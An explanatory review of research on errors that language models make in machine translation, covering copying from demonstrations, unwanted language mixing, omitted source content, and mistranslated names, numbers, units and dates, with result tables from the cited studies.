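Alves and colleagues tested whether a model fine-tuned on translation can still use demonstrations. They trained Llama models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to translate between English and five other European languages. They trained one version on plain requests only, and the other with zero to five randomly chosen demonstrations before each training sentence. They tested both versions with no demonstrations and with five.

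Adding demonstrations to the prompt generally made the version trained without them worse. On German legal texts translated into English, the 7-billion-parameter model's COMET score fell from 84.1 to 82.7 when the prompt included five demonstrations. The score of the version trained with demonstrations barely changed, from 84.3 to 84.4.

The researchers also counted the sentences that demonstrations ruined, meaning those whose translation scored above 30 BLEU without demonstrations and below 3 with them.

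| Test texts | 7B, trained without demonstrations | 13B, trained without | 7B, trained with them | 13B, trained with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia-style | 0.12% | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Medical | 1.09% | 0.29% | 0.05% | 0.00% |
| Legal | 2.70% | 0.48% | 0.05% | 0.15% |
| Covid-19 | 0.60% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| Customer chat | 1.80% | 0.51% | 0.23% | 0.00% |

Alves and colleagues call all these outputs hallucinations. They read the outputs and found endless repetition, text unrelated to the source and output in the wrong language. Copying from the source or the demonstrations was also common. The models trained with demonstrations no longer copied, but a few serious failures of other kinds remained.

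They didn't test why the copying stopped. The most likely reason is that training penalized it. When a training prompt contains demonstrations, repeating a whole demonstration is always wrong, while borrowing a term from it, as with "GMOs", is sometimes right. The model would then learn to use demonstrations without copying them outright. But perhaps the first version failed because it hadn't been trained on such long prompts. Training a third version on prompts padded with irrelevant text would help distinguish between these explanations.

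The count also misses most copying. A copied abbreviation can't lower a sentence's score below 3 BLEU, and a sentence that the model copies both with and without demonstrations never scores above 30.

### Mixed languages in chat

Most research on unwanted code-switching concerns chat models answering questions, so the rates it reports don't carry over directly to translation. The main benchmark, introduced in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024), has about 7,000 prompts in 15 languages. In the monolingual part, users write in the language they expect the answer in. In the cross-lingual part, an English prompt asks for an answer in another language, which is closer to a translation request.

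The line-level pass rate is the share of responses in which a language identifier finds every line to be in the right language. The word-level pass rate is the share of the remaining responses without a stray foreign word. For languages in non-Latin scripts, the test looks for uncapitalised English words that would not normally occur there. These are some of the averages, with the word-level rates covering six languages in non-Latin scripts:

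| Model | Lines, monolingual | Lines, cross-lingual | Words, monolingual | Words, cross-lingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 48.3% | 38.4% | 97.9% | 84.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 46.0% | 30.3% | 93.0% | 94.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.0% | 81.4% | 99.5% | 95.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 73.0% | 69.0% | 73.7% | 68.2% |
| Command R+ | 99.2% | 91.2% | 99.4% | 95.1% |
| GPT-4o | 98.9% | 92.4% | 99.7% | 98.1% |

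Most replies that failed the line-level test were in English, the wrong language. The word-level rate measures actual code-switching, but it can make a bad model look good because it covers only replies that passed the line-level test. Just 0.3% of Llama 2's replies to Arabic prompts passed, so almost none were left for the word-level test.

The word test also looks only for English in these languages, so it misses other mixtures. *OLA* tested chat models on questions that mixed Korean and English. Some answers switched into Chinese or Cyrillic script, occasionally in the middle of a word, with the new script continuing the word's pronunciation. This is a clear case of code-switching, because neither script was in the question.

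For the base version of Cohere's Command R, demonstrations mainly reduced the number of whole lines in the wrong language. With a question-and-answer layout, the model passed the cross-lingual line test 20.9% of the time without demonstrations and 95.0% with five, even though the demonstrations were not in the language of the answer. Its word-level pass rate rose only from 97.0% to 99.7%. For the instruction-tuned Command R, one demonstration raised the cross-lingual line pass rate from 68.1% to 82.9% but lowered the monolingual rate from 98.6% to 68.3%.

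### Where in the network the switch happens

Marchisio and colleagues call the first token in the wrong language the confusion point. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025) replaced only this token in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3's responses to chat prompts, using the token that a multilingually tuned version of the model would have written. This raised the share of responses with every line in the right language from 36.5% to 68.9%.

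They then read out the ten most likely next tokens at each layer. English dominated the early and middle layers, which matches the earlier findings on intermediate steps through English. When the model answered correctly, the target language overtook English in the last few layers, but it did not do so just before a confusion point.

Nie and colleagues also looked for the neurons responsible. They set to zero the activity of the 100 neurons whose influence at confusion points fell most after multilingual tuning. The share of lines in the right language rose from 35.7% to 77.8%, while accuracy on a test of sentence meaning fell from 46.4% to 44.9%. Zeroing the 100 neurons that appeared most often at confusion points had no effect, so the comparison with the tuned model was essential for choosing the right neurons. Japanese and Korean improved much less than most of the other languages.

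The last layers also seem to matter in other models. *LinguaMap* (2026) found that in the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, the target language's probability started to rise only after layer 55.

In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a sparse-autoencoder feature for Chinese rises over the tokens before a response switches unexpectedly into Chinese. Subtracting this feature at the final layer made such switches rarer. In *SASFT*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) trained models to keep these language features at normal levels. Across five models and three languages, this generally cut unexpected switches by more than half compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

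### Filtering words as the model writes

Zhang, Huang and colleagues had models translate English sentences into languages with non-Latin scripts, such as Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai. They kept only sentences whose human translations contained no Latin letters, so any Latin letter in the output was probably an error.

The Language Confusion Gate is a small network that filters the model's candidate tokens. Before each token, it uses the model's last internal state to predict which groups of scripts are acceptable next, and it blocks candidates from the other groups. It never blocks the script of the preceding word, and it blocks nothing when none of the model's top candidates come from the groups it would allow.

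| Model | Outputs with Latin letters | With the filter | Outputs with Chinese or Japanese characters | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 12.1% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.4% | 2.9% | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.4% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Larger commercial models of 2025 made these errors less often without the filter. Latin letters appeared in 0.67% of GPT-5-Chat's translations, 0.50% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 0.35% of Claude Sonnet 4's. GPT-5-Chat wrote Chinese or Japanese characters in 0.57% of its outputs, and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote none.

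The filter stops both code-switching and copied source words, but only when the scripts differ, so it would not catch an English sentence returned in place of a Portuguese one. It also blocks some legitimate words. It allowed 86.7% of the English words that human judges found natural in Qwen3 8B's translations. On sentences where Latin letters can be appropriate, the share of Qwen's outputs containing them fell from 46% to 26% with the filter, compared with 38% of the human translations. The researchers consider this close enough, but the lower share suggests that the filter removes some names and terms that a translator would have kept.

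### Weighing the causes

English-heavy training explains why models write whole lines in English better than it explains why they insert stray words. Llama 2's base model passed the monolingual line test 98.5% of the time on six languages, and its instruction-tuned version only 6.0%. When Marchisio and colleagues tuned Command R's base model on English-only data, its line-level pass rate fell from 86.2% to 77.8%, while tuning on a mixture with 10% multilingual data raised it to 98.3%. But the word-level pass rate fell from 98.7% to 96.2% with the English-only data and to 95.5% with the mixture, so adding other languages did not reduce code-switching.

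An imbalance in the lengths of the vectors that models store for tokens may also contribute. A token's score is proportional to its vector's length times how well the vector's direction matches the model's current state. With invented numbers, a Hebrew word with length 1.0 and match 0.50 scores 0.50, while a Chinese word with length 1.2 and match 0.45 scores 0.54, so the Chinese word scores higher despite its worse match. In Qwen3 8B, 10.7% of Chinese and Japanese tokens were among the longest 5% of vectors, compared with 0.14% of tokens from less common scripts. Vector length can't be the full explanation, because OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS had no Chinese or Japanese tokens in that top group, yet 0.38% of its answers to programming problems in Arabic and Hebrew contained such characters.

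Sampling temperature matters mostly when it is high. Command R's word-level pass rate in chat was 97.2% at a temperature of zero, 94.2% at 0.7 and 86.5% at 1.0. The model also tended to switch languages where its next-token probabilities were more evenly spread. Their entropy averaged 1.23 at confusion points and 0.36 elsewhere, though the sample had only nine such points. In Qwen3 8B's translations, however, the wrong-language token was the most likely one 57% of the time, so always choosing the most likely token reduced the share of outputs with Chinese or Japanese characters only from 4.5% to 4.2%.

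Missing vocabulary plausibly explains why a model copies technical terms, but it is a less convincing explanation for common words such as "yard". In Qwen3 8B's translations, a token in the right language was among the top three candidates 99.3% of the time. But that token might have begun the wrong word, so the model may still have lacked the right one. In Petty and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 left source words in place even though the prompt contained every word it needed, which suggests that a model can also copy a word because it fails to look it up.

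Preference training, which teaches a model to favour answers that people or other models rate highly, had mixed effects on Command R. After multilingual preference training, the cross-lingual line-level rate rose from 78.2% to 89.4%, while the word-level rate fell from 90.0% to 86.9%. English-only preference training produced the same pattern. Presumably the raters favoured good answers even when they contained a stray foreign word.

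Preference training aimed at language mixing reduces it but can lower accuracy on other tasks. *TLPO* (Choo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared training methods on four small chat models answering in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. Two standard preference methods raised the share of responses without language mixing from 96.7% to 98.3% and 97.3%, but average accuracy on other tests fell from 58.4% to about 55% or 56%. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share to 99.1% but lowered accuracy to 50.7%. The paper's own method, which adjusts only the most likely candidate tokens at the point where the wrong language appears, reached 99.2% with accuracy at 58.1%.

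English words don't count as errors in those figures. When Choo and colleagues counted any English as an error, only 63.3% of the original models' responses were clean. Their method raised that to 77.6%, and accuracy dropped from 58.2% to 56.2%.

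## Omission: source content left out

A missing clause usually can't be seen in the translation itself, unlike a copied phrase or a stray foreign word. For example, a German patient leaflet might say "Patienten können die Tabletten nach einer Woche absetzen, sofern sie kein Fieber mehr haben" (patients can stop taking the tablets after a week, provided they no longer have a fever). A model might translate this as "Patients can stop taking the tablets after a week." The English is fluent and every word has a basis in the source, so only someone who compares it with the German will notice that the condition is missing.

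### What counts as omission

An omission is source content that a reader can't recover from the translation, so a translation can be shorter than its source without omitting anything.

| Output for the leaflet sentence | What is missing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Patients can stop taking the tablets after a week." | The condition | Omission |
| "Patients can stop taking the tablets after a week if the fever has gone." | Nothing | Legitimate condensation |
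| "Patients can stop after a week if they no longer have a fever", under the heading "Your tablets" | "The tablets", which the heading supplies | Implicit meaning, no error |
| "Patients can stop taking the tablets after a week if they are better." | The fever, replaced by something vaguer | Vague translation |
| "Patients can stop taking the tablets after a week, provided they no" | The end of the sentence | Output cut short |

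Many researchers use "under-translation" to mean omission. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* uses it only for vague wording such as "if they are better". In that scheme, annotators mark omissions only in the source, because the translation has nothing to highlight.

A length limit, a stop rule or a broken connection can cut output short, and a better prompt won't fix any of these. If the cut falls between two paragraphs, the result looks finished. *Failure-Aware Long-Form Translation* (2026) points out that a request can succeed technically and still return a truncated text. A program should therefore check the stop reason that the provider returns.

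A source text may itself omit content, as Buddhist texts in Pali do when they abbreviate repeated passages with ellipsis marks. A translator can either restore the passage or keep the abbreviation. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026), an audit of machine translations from Pali, counted unresolved abbreviations as 60 minor errors and 11 major ones. An editor who wanted a close translation might not count these as errors.

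### PaLM and the best systems of 2021

*Prompting PaLM for Translation* (Vilar, Freitag and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest early measurement of omission. It tested PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter base model, whose training text was 78% English. Given five demonstrations, PaLM translated news sentences from the 2021 WMT test one at a time. The paper compared its translations with those of the best 2021 entry in each direction, a system trained specifically for translation.

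Four to seven professional translators per translation direction marked the errors under the MQM scheme. A major error added 5 penalty points, a minor error 1, and a minor punctuation error 0.1, so lower scores are better. Each segment was judged by one translator, and only the first 12 segments of each document counted.

| Direction | Major omissions: PaLM | Best 2021 system | Accuracy penalty: PaLM | Best 2021 system | Fluency penalty: PaLM | Best 2021 system |
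|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 26 | 7 | 1.12 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| German to English | 51 | 19 | 1.43 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| English to Chinese | 80 | 46 | 2.69 | 1.96 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Chinese to English | 109 | 42 | 2.97 | 2.43 | 0.62 | 0.68 |

PaLM was nearly as fluent as the dedicated systems, and slightly more fluent from Chinese into English. It also had fewer awkward phrases in three of the four directions. Almost all of the difference in quality was in accuracy, and omission made up the largest share. When the MQM weights are applied to the published error counts, omissions account for roughly half of PaLM's overall deficit from German into English and a third from English into German.

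One published example is a German sentence about North Korea sealing off a city after its first official suspected case of coronavirus. PaLM's translation reads well but leaves out "official". It also gives the city 300,000 inhabitants, a figure that isn't in the source.

Stopping PaLM at the first line break probably caused few of these omissions, since each source and each translation in the demonstrations was a single sentence. Despite the omissions, PaLM's total penalty was about the same as that of Google Translate, a dedicated system, from English into German (1.58 against 1.59) and into Chinese (3.24 against 3.23).

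### Why a missing clause costs so little

Suppose a model has written "Patients can stop taking the tablets after a week", and the source sentence has another clause. The model can end the sentence there or continue, and only the source makes continuing more likely. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that a full stop is six times as likely as another clause in ordinary English, a difference of about 1.8 nats. If the evidence from the source for another clause is weaker than that, the most likely next token is the full stop, and the clause is left out. Nothing that follows will look wrong, because everything the model has written so far is true to the source.

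Training on ordinary text does little to discourage omission. In training, the model predicts each token of an existing text. If it gives a 50% probability to the token that starts a clause and 50% to skipping the clause, its loss at that position is 0.69 nats (the natural logarithm of 2). It then receives the correct token and can predict the rest of the clause well, so the loss from that position averages only 0.035 nats per token over a 20-token sentence. Yet a model with those probabilities would drop the clause half the time if it sampled its output.

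The same arithmetic applies to dedicated models, but in training they always had a source sentence to settle the choice. PaLM's translations are fluent but omit content, which fits this account, though Vilar and colleagues didn't test it. Contrastive decoding with a random source would not help much here, as with "Dog bites man".

### Demonstrations that leave things out

A demonstration whose translation leaves out part of its source shows the model that omissions are acceptable. Such pairs are common because good translators of magazine articles merge and cut sentences, and programs that collect translated pairs from the web often match a sentence with the wrong translation.

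Some of PaLM's demonstrations also left out source content. When Vilar and colleagues picked demonstrations for their similarity to the source, one German sentence about a team winning two trophies with a strengthened squad came with an English translation that doesn't mention the squad. PaLM then translated "Pflichtaufgaben" (compulsory tasks) in a quotation as just "tasks". With random, unrelated demonstrations, its translation was much clumsier but kept "compulsory". The researchers include the example to show that similar demonstrations can help, and the translation was better overall with them. One example can't prove that the loose pairs caused the omission.

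Badly matched pairs do more damage, as they did with GLM-130B. When PaLM translated a sentence about the guitarist Peter Green, all five demonstrations paired a German sentence about a musician or band with an English sentence that didn't translate it. PaLM wrote about a debut album that isn't in the source, and left out Green, his recovery from drugs and the end of his band. With random demonstrations, it translated the sentence almost perfectly.

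The averages suggest that mismatched pairs matter more than free translation. From German into English, PaLM's total MQM penalty was 3.03 with demonstrations similar to the input from a huge web-crawled collection, 1.92 with random ones from older WMT test sets, and 1.89 with paragraphs from professionally edited bilingual articles, which translate quite freely. For Chinese, the articles did worse than the WMT sentences, at 3.70 against 3.24 into Chinese and 3.89 against 3.60 into English. The penalties cover all errors, so they don't show how many of the extra errors were omissions.

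### Unaligned source words

Marking omissions by hand is expensive, so researchers have looked for signs of omission that a program can count. A word aligner links source words to the words that translate them. In the leaflet example, six of the 14 German words have no match in the shortened translation.

Hendy, Abdelrehim and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are GPT Models at Machine Translation?*, counted the source words left unaligned by text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, and by Microsoft Translator. GPT-3.5 left slightly more source words unaligned in seven of eight directions into English, and more on average from English into other languages. There was no clear difference between the systems when translating between French and German. The figures from German into French were 11.42 for GPT-3.5 and 10.91 for Microsoft Translator, and those from French into German were 21.77 for GPT-3.5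 and 21.87 for Microsoft Translator.

Hendy and colleagues attribute such effects partly to "language modelling bias", which is much the same as over-reliance on likely text. They found clearer signs of it in punctuation. When a source sentence lacked a final full stop, GPT-3.5 added one much more often than Microsoft Translator did.

But an unaligned word can also result from a good paraphrase. "If the fever has gone" conveys the whole condition in the leaflet, yet an aligner may find no match for "sie" (they) or "haben" (have). In one of Hendy and colleagues' examples, GPT-3.5 dropped "#NUMBER#", apparently a leftover placeholder, from a sentence about a cancellation email. Microsoft Translator kept it, and many readers would prefer GPT-3.5's version. *Do GPTs Produce Less Literal Translations?* (2023) found the same excess of unaligned words in GPT models whose automatic quality scores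 were similar to dedicated systems' scores, and interpreted it as a sign of freer translation.

Dedicated translation systems also omit content. Hendy and colleagues read Japanese and English translations and found that the best WMT system often added or left out content when the source was an incomplete, colloquial sentence, while GPT-3.5 translated such sentences reasonably. Not every missing word can be explained as paraphrase. GPT-5 left out words in the invented languages of Petty and colleagues, where each sentence had a fixed correct translation.

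### Training a model to cover the source

If unaligned words are a sign of omission, a model could learn to avoid them. In *Word Alignment as Preference for Machine Translation*, Wu, Nagata and colleagues (2024) tried training ALMA-13B, a Llama-based translation model, to do this.

1. They took the source sentences from ALMA's own training data and collected three translations of each, one by a human, one by ChatGPT and one by DeepL (Google Translate for Icelandic).
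2. A word aligner gave each translation a coverage score, the percentage of source words with at least one partner. The shortened leaflet sentence would score 57.
3. The translation with the highest coverage became the preferred one and the one with the lowest became the rejected one. The researchers discarded pairs that differed by less than 5 points or were too similar in meaning, and preferred translations that had copied the source.
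4. They trained ALMA on the remaining 20,074 pairs with direct preference optimisation, a form of preference training.

For a source x, a preferred translation y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, the training minimises

−log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] )

Here π is the probability under the model being trained, π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the original model, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to the range 0 to 1. The loss falls when the model raises the probability of the fuller translation relative to the sparser one, compared with the frozen copy. Unlike ordinary training, this penalises a missing clause directly, because the incomplete translation is a whole-sentence example to avoid.

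Three volunteers then compared the two models' English translations of 100 Chinese sentences, without knowing which model wrote which. These were the sentences on which the original model had scored lowest by COMET.

| Omission | Original ALMA-13B | After alignment training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0% | 80.0% |
| Small | 25.3% | 16.7% |
| Partial | 13.7% | 5.3% |
| Full | 4.3% | 0.0% |

The comparison is somewhat biased toward the new model because the researchers chose sentences that the original had translated badly. Almost any different model would have looked better on them. A further experiment suggests that some of the gain is real, since ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred translations gave much better BLEU scores than fine-tuning on the rejected ones, for both hard and easy sentences.

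Over the whole test set, BLEU rose slightly and COMET fell slightly, which the coverage score may partly explain. Most of the preferred translations came from ChatGPT, and the method rejected a large share of the human ones. Some of those were probably bad, as Wu and colleagues suggest, but others may have been good translations that condensed the source. A model trained on these preferences learns to be literal as well as complete. *M²PO* (2025) likewise describes alignment-based training as often reducing general quality.

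### Long passages and whole documents

In a long document the model can drop whole sentences. After translating one sentence it has to find the next one in the source, and if it skips ahead, the translation may read just as smoothly. Hendy and colleagues saw GPT-3.5 skip sentences when it translated several at once, and had to insert blank lines in the output before they could score it. Its average scores still stayed about the same or improved slightly with passages of up to 32 sentences.

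*Source-primed Multi-turn Conversation Helps Large Language Models Translate Documents* (Hu, Vamvas and Sennrich, 2025) compared the length of translations with that of human references. When a model translated an entire document at once, its output for the ten longest documents was clearly too short. Translating paragraph by paragraph reduced the gap. The best method gave the model the full document first, then asked it to translate one paragraph per conversation turn, with the earlier turns kept in its context. This raised document-level BLEU from 20.68 to 23.22 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but only from 31.98 to 32.51 for GPT-4o mini. The survey *Beyond the Sentence* (2025) describes another remedy, an agent that forces the model to translate each sentence in turn.

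Output length is a crude check for omission. *AFRIDOC-MT* (2025), a study of African languages, flags an output as too short if it is less than 70% as long as the reference. A translation of a ten-sentence passage could leave out two sentences and still pass.

Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents*, use a program that splits a translation into sentences, pairs them with source sentences by meaning, and gives the worst possible score to any sentence without a match. They had seven open models, released in 2024, translate a Chinese book into English in pieces of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. Most models got sharply worse at 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, and the number of unmatched sentences rose with the length of the pieces. At 4,000 tokens, EuroLLM stopped translating and wrote a summary in English. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5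 was much steadier and improved slightly up to 4,000 tokens.

Unmatched sentences include both missing and invented ones, so omission doesn't account for all of the rise. The program also misses some cases. When Wang and colleagues deleted 10% of the sentences from a set of translations, it reported only 5.8% as unmatched.

Other automatic checks also get weaker as texts get longer. *Same evaluation, more tokens* (2025) found that language models used as judges flag significantly fewer errors in a whole document than in the same document cut into pieces. Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2026) observed in *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints* that word aligners start to link unrelated words, often repeated names. Automatic counts of omissions in long texts are therefore probably too low.

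### Do current models still omit more?

The strongest models of 2026 differ widely in how often they omit content. *From Outliers to Errors* tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 on Pali. Among the translations that deviated most from the references, omission or truncation was the most common kind of major error, with 52 of 169 cases, and Grok 4.3 produced 48 of those 52. GPT-5.5 had only nine major errors of any kind in that group, and Gemini's most common error was confusing who did what.

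In *AfriScience-MT* (2026), four closed models translated whole scientific documents between English and African languages, and two language models judged the translations. Wrong translations and omissions made up most of the accuracy errors for all four translation models, while additions were few. The two newer models made fewer errors, and for translation out of English the improvement was mainly in wrong translations and omissions.

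*Enhancing Document-Level Machine Translation via Filtered Synthetic Corpora and Two-Stage LLM Adaptation* (2026) still gives omissions and hallucinations as the reason conventional translation models predominate in practice. That concern is reasonable for small models, such as the 1-billion-parameter Llama trained in the paper. For the best general models, the PaLM counts and GPT-3.5 alignments no longer support it, and the recent figures compare language models only with one another, not with dedicated translation models. A fair comparison would also have to account for how people use each kind of model, because a dedicated model that receives one sentence at a time can drop a clause but can't skip to the next paragraph.

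## Names, dates, numbers and rare terms

An ordinary phrase has many good translations, but a date, a dose or a surname has only one or two, and anything else is an error. A reader who has only the translation can't spot most wrong names or numbers, just as they can't spot a missing clause. For example, "The trial starts on 15 March" reads well even if the source says 14 March.

Average scores hardly change when a system gets more names, dates, numbers and rare terms right. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) describes translating text into Indian languages with a prompt that could ask for native digits in ordinary prose and the digits 0 to 9 in code, equations and web addresses. The model sometimes put native digits in the code too, partly because a line at the end of the prompt stressed native Hindi digits. Removing that line cut the detected violations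 from 1,012 to 607, but the mean automatic MQM score rose only from 96.0 to 96.1.

### Translate, transliterate, copy or look up

A translator can translate a name, transliterate it (write its sounds in another alphabet), copy it unchanged, or use an existing equivalent in the target language. The right choice depends on the name.

| Item | What to do | Correct English | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
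| The Russian surname Кузнецов | Transliterate | Kuznetsov | "Smith", a translation of its meaning |
| Employee number 10000000 | Copy | 10000000 | "10,000,000", as if it were a quantity |
| The German court Bundesverfassungsgericht | Translate | Federal Constitutional Court | The German name, left as it is |
| The Italian book title *Il Giovane Holden* | Use the established equivalent | *The Catcher in the Rye* | "The Young Holden" |

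The book title is the hardest of these, because knowing both languages isn't enough to translate it. *Il Giovane Holden* literally means "The Young Holden", so a translator has to know that it is the Italian title of Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*.

### Supplying the name

In *Towards Cross-Cultural Machine Translation with Retrieval-Augmented Generation from Multilingual Knowledge Graphs*, Conia, Lee and colleagues (2024) built XC-Translate, a test of name translation. They searched Wikidata, a free database of facts about people, places and works, for entities whose English names differ greatly from their French, German, Italian and Spanish names. Human translators then put short English questions about these entities into ten languages and listed every acceptable form of each name. Entity accuracy is the share of names for which the output contains one of the listed forms.

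GPT-4 got 25.3% of the names right and NLLB got 17.9%, although their COMET scores were almost identical (82.1 and 81.9). GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 36.4% for Turkish to 5.4% for Thai. Fine-tuning NLLB to use names from Wikidata raised its accuracy to 41.1%. For each sentence, a search program found up to three relevant entries, and the system added their target-language names to the input. The right entry was among those three for 92.1% of sentences, so the model must often have had the right name in its input and not used it.

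These percentages are a poor guide to how models translate names in general, because the researchers deliberately chose names that a literal translation would get wrong, which rules out names like "Angela Merkel".

In 2025 the same test became a task at SemEval, an annual series of language-processing competitions. Conia, Li and colleagues (2025) report results for 25 teams in *SemEval-2025 Task 2*. Some systems received the Wikidata entry for the entity in each sentence, and the organisers ranked these separately from systems that did not.

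| Team and model | Received the Wikidata entry? | Entity accuracy | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pingan, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 72B | Yes | 89.1% | 94.7 |
| RAGthoven, GPT-4o | Yes | 88.5% | 95.0 |
| SALT, fine-tuned system that looked names up itself | No | 77.1% | 91.8 |
| RAGthoven, GPT-4o | No | 45.3% | 91.7 |
| HausaNLP, Gemini, zero-shot | No | 33.6% | 89.3 |

The two RAGthoven submissions give the cleanest comparison because one team made both with the same model. Receiving the entry nearly doubled accuracy. Without it, RAGthoven trailed SALT by 32 points on names but only 0.1 points on COMET, so a team choosing by COMET would have had almost no reason to prefer SALT's system.

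Even when the entry supplied the name, no system on the main leaderboard got more than 89.1% of names right. According to the organisers, models sometimes ignored the supplied name and translated literally, perhaps because the official title looked unrelated to the English one. Others inserted the name without changing its grammatical form to fit the sentence. In German, for example, *Der Fänger im Roggen* has to become "des *Fängers im Roggen*" in "the plot of *The Catcher in the Rye*".

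*CHILL at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (2025) reports the same difficulty. The team had GPT-4o check its own translation for the right name and overall quality, then revise it. The system's accuracy was 88.5%, matching RAGthoven's GPT-4o system with the Wikidata entry, so checking and revising probably helped little.

### Numbers that change their units

Large numbers are hard to translate between Chinese and English because the two languages count in different steps. English has a new word for every three zeros (thousand, million, billion). Chinese has one for every four, with *wan* (万) for ten thousand and *yi* (亿) for a hundred million. To translate 3.2亿, the model has to change both the unit and the digits in front of it:

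3.2 yi = 3.2 × 100,000,000 = 320,000,000 = 320 million

A model that gets only part of this right will write a perfectly normal English number.

| Output for 3.2亿 | What went wrong | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 billion | Kept the digits and took *yi* for "billion" | 10 times too large |
| 3.2 million | Kept the digits and took *yi* for "million" | 100 times too small |
| 32 million | Moved the decimal point one place instead of two | 10 times too small |
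| 3.2 hundred million | Right value, but not how English speakers say it | None |

Tang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models*, tested numbers from real business texts in both directions. One of their Chinese sentences gives four figures for a company, and these are the amounts that appeared in the English translations:

| | Revenue | Net profit | Total assets | Cash |
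|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | $100 billion | $50 million | $350 billion | $13.4 billion |
| Llama 3.1 8B | $10 billion | $50 million | $35 billion | $3.4 billion |
| Llama 3.1 70B | $100 billion | $500 million | $350 billion | $13.4 billion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | $100 billion | $50 million | $3.5 trillion | $13.4 billion |
| Qwen 72B | $100 billion | $500 million | $350 billion | $13.4 billion |

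Most of these mistakes are off by exactly a factor of ten. Google Translate got all four amounts right, and Tang and colleagues count its translation as accurate. But it left out "net profit", so in its translation revenue "exceeded $100 billion, reaching $50 million", an error you will not find by checking only the numbers.

Nine models from 2024 or earlier had an average pass rate on large units of 78.0% from Chinese into English and 81.9% from English into Chinese. Decimals passed about 99% of the time, and number strings, such as employee numbers, passed at least 97% of the time. GLM-4-9B, a later and much smaller relative of GLM-130B, passed 98.9% of the large units into English, so Tang and colleagues overstate the problem when they argue that language models lack the ability to convert units. Llama 3.1 70B passed only 82.7%, fewer than the 8-billion-parameter version (87.3%) or NLLB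 (90.8%). Practice with Chinese numbers probably matters more than model size.

Putting the conversion rules in the prompt helped the weakest model most. BLOOMZ-7B-MT, a version of BLOOM tuned for translation, went from 11.1% to 46.3%, but Llama 3.1 8B went only from 87.3% to 89.7%. In the company example, Llama with the rules corrected the total assets but changed the revenue from $10 billion, which was too low, to $1 trillion, which is too high. Extracting the numbers and having a program convert them worked better for all three models that Tang and colleagues tried.

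Indian languages use different number units. A *lakh* is 100,000 and a *crore* is 10 million, so 320 million is 32 crore. Comma placement also differs, as in 32,00,00,000. A model that reads these groups as English thousands and millions can get the number wrong even though the digits are the same.

Some languages also have their own digits. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) asked four large models to rewrite numbers from 20 scripts in the digits 0 to 9. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 92% right on average, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro 89%, and Llama 3.3 70B 77%. All four were perfect on the digits used for Hindi, Bengali and Thai. On Chinese numerals Claude was again perfect, but Gemini got 37% right and Llama 20%. The researchers attribute most failures to not recognising the script. That can't fully explain the errors on Chinese, since Gemini and Llama each named the script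 correctly 77% of the time.

### Dates, times and decimal points

German and English swap the comma and the period in numbers, so the German 123.456 is 123,456 in English. A model that copies the German number unchanged makes it a thousand times smaller. Copying the order of the day and month can also change a date. The German 3.7.1986 is 3 July, but an American reads 3/7/1986 as 7 March.

In *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations*, Kaye (2026) tested how well five models, none above about 8 billion parameters, translated numbers, dates and times between English and German. Each item could earn one point for its value and one for its format. The best model, Qwen3 4B, scored 92% on numbers, 81% on dates and 73% on times when translating into German, and 88%, 64% and 75% when translating into English. Two of the three models tuned for translation did far worse than the general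 ones, partly because they tended to spell dates out in words, which earned no points. Low date scores therefore overstate how often the models got dates wrong.

Some errors changed a time or date. One model turned "14 Uhr" (2 pm) into "2:30 pm", and others dropped the day from a date. One of Kaye's prompts contains an example that pairs 2:30 pm with 14:30 Uhr, so the model may have copied the extra half hour from it. Two models returned a version of that example sentence instead of a translation.

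Kaye cites "17/02/2014" written out as "seventeenth February two thousand twenty four" as another example of a model giving the right value in the wrong format, but the year is off by ten. Either the model made the mistake or Kaye did while writing it up. In both cases Kaye missed it while looking for wrong years, which shows how easy they are to overlook.

Adding the German and English conventions to the prompt raised the average score from 50.3% to 53.3%. With prompts that also asked for British English and the German of Germany, adding the conventions raised it from 49.8% to 53.8%. Only the second increase met Kaye's threshold for statistical significance.

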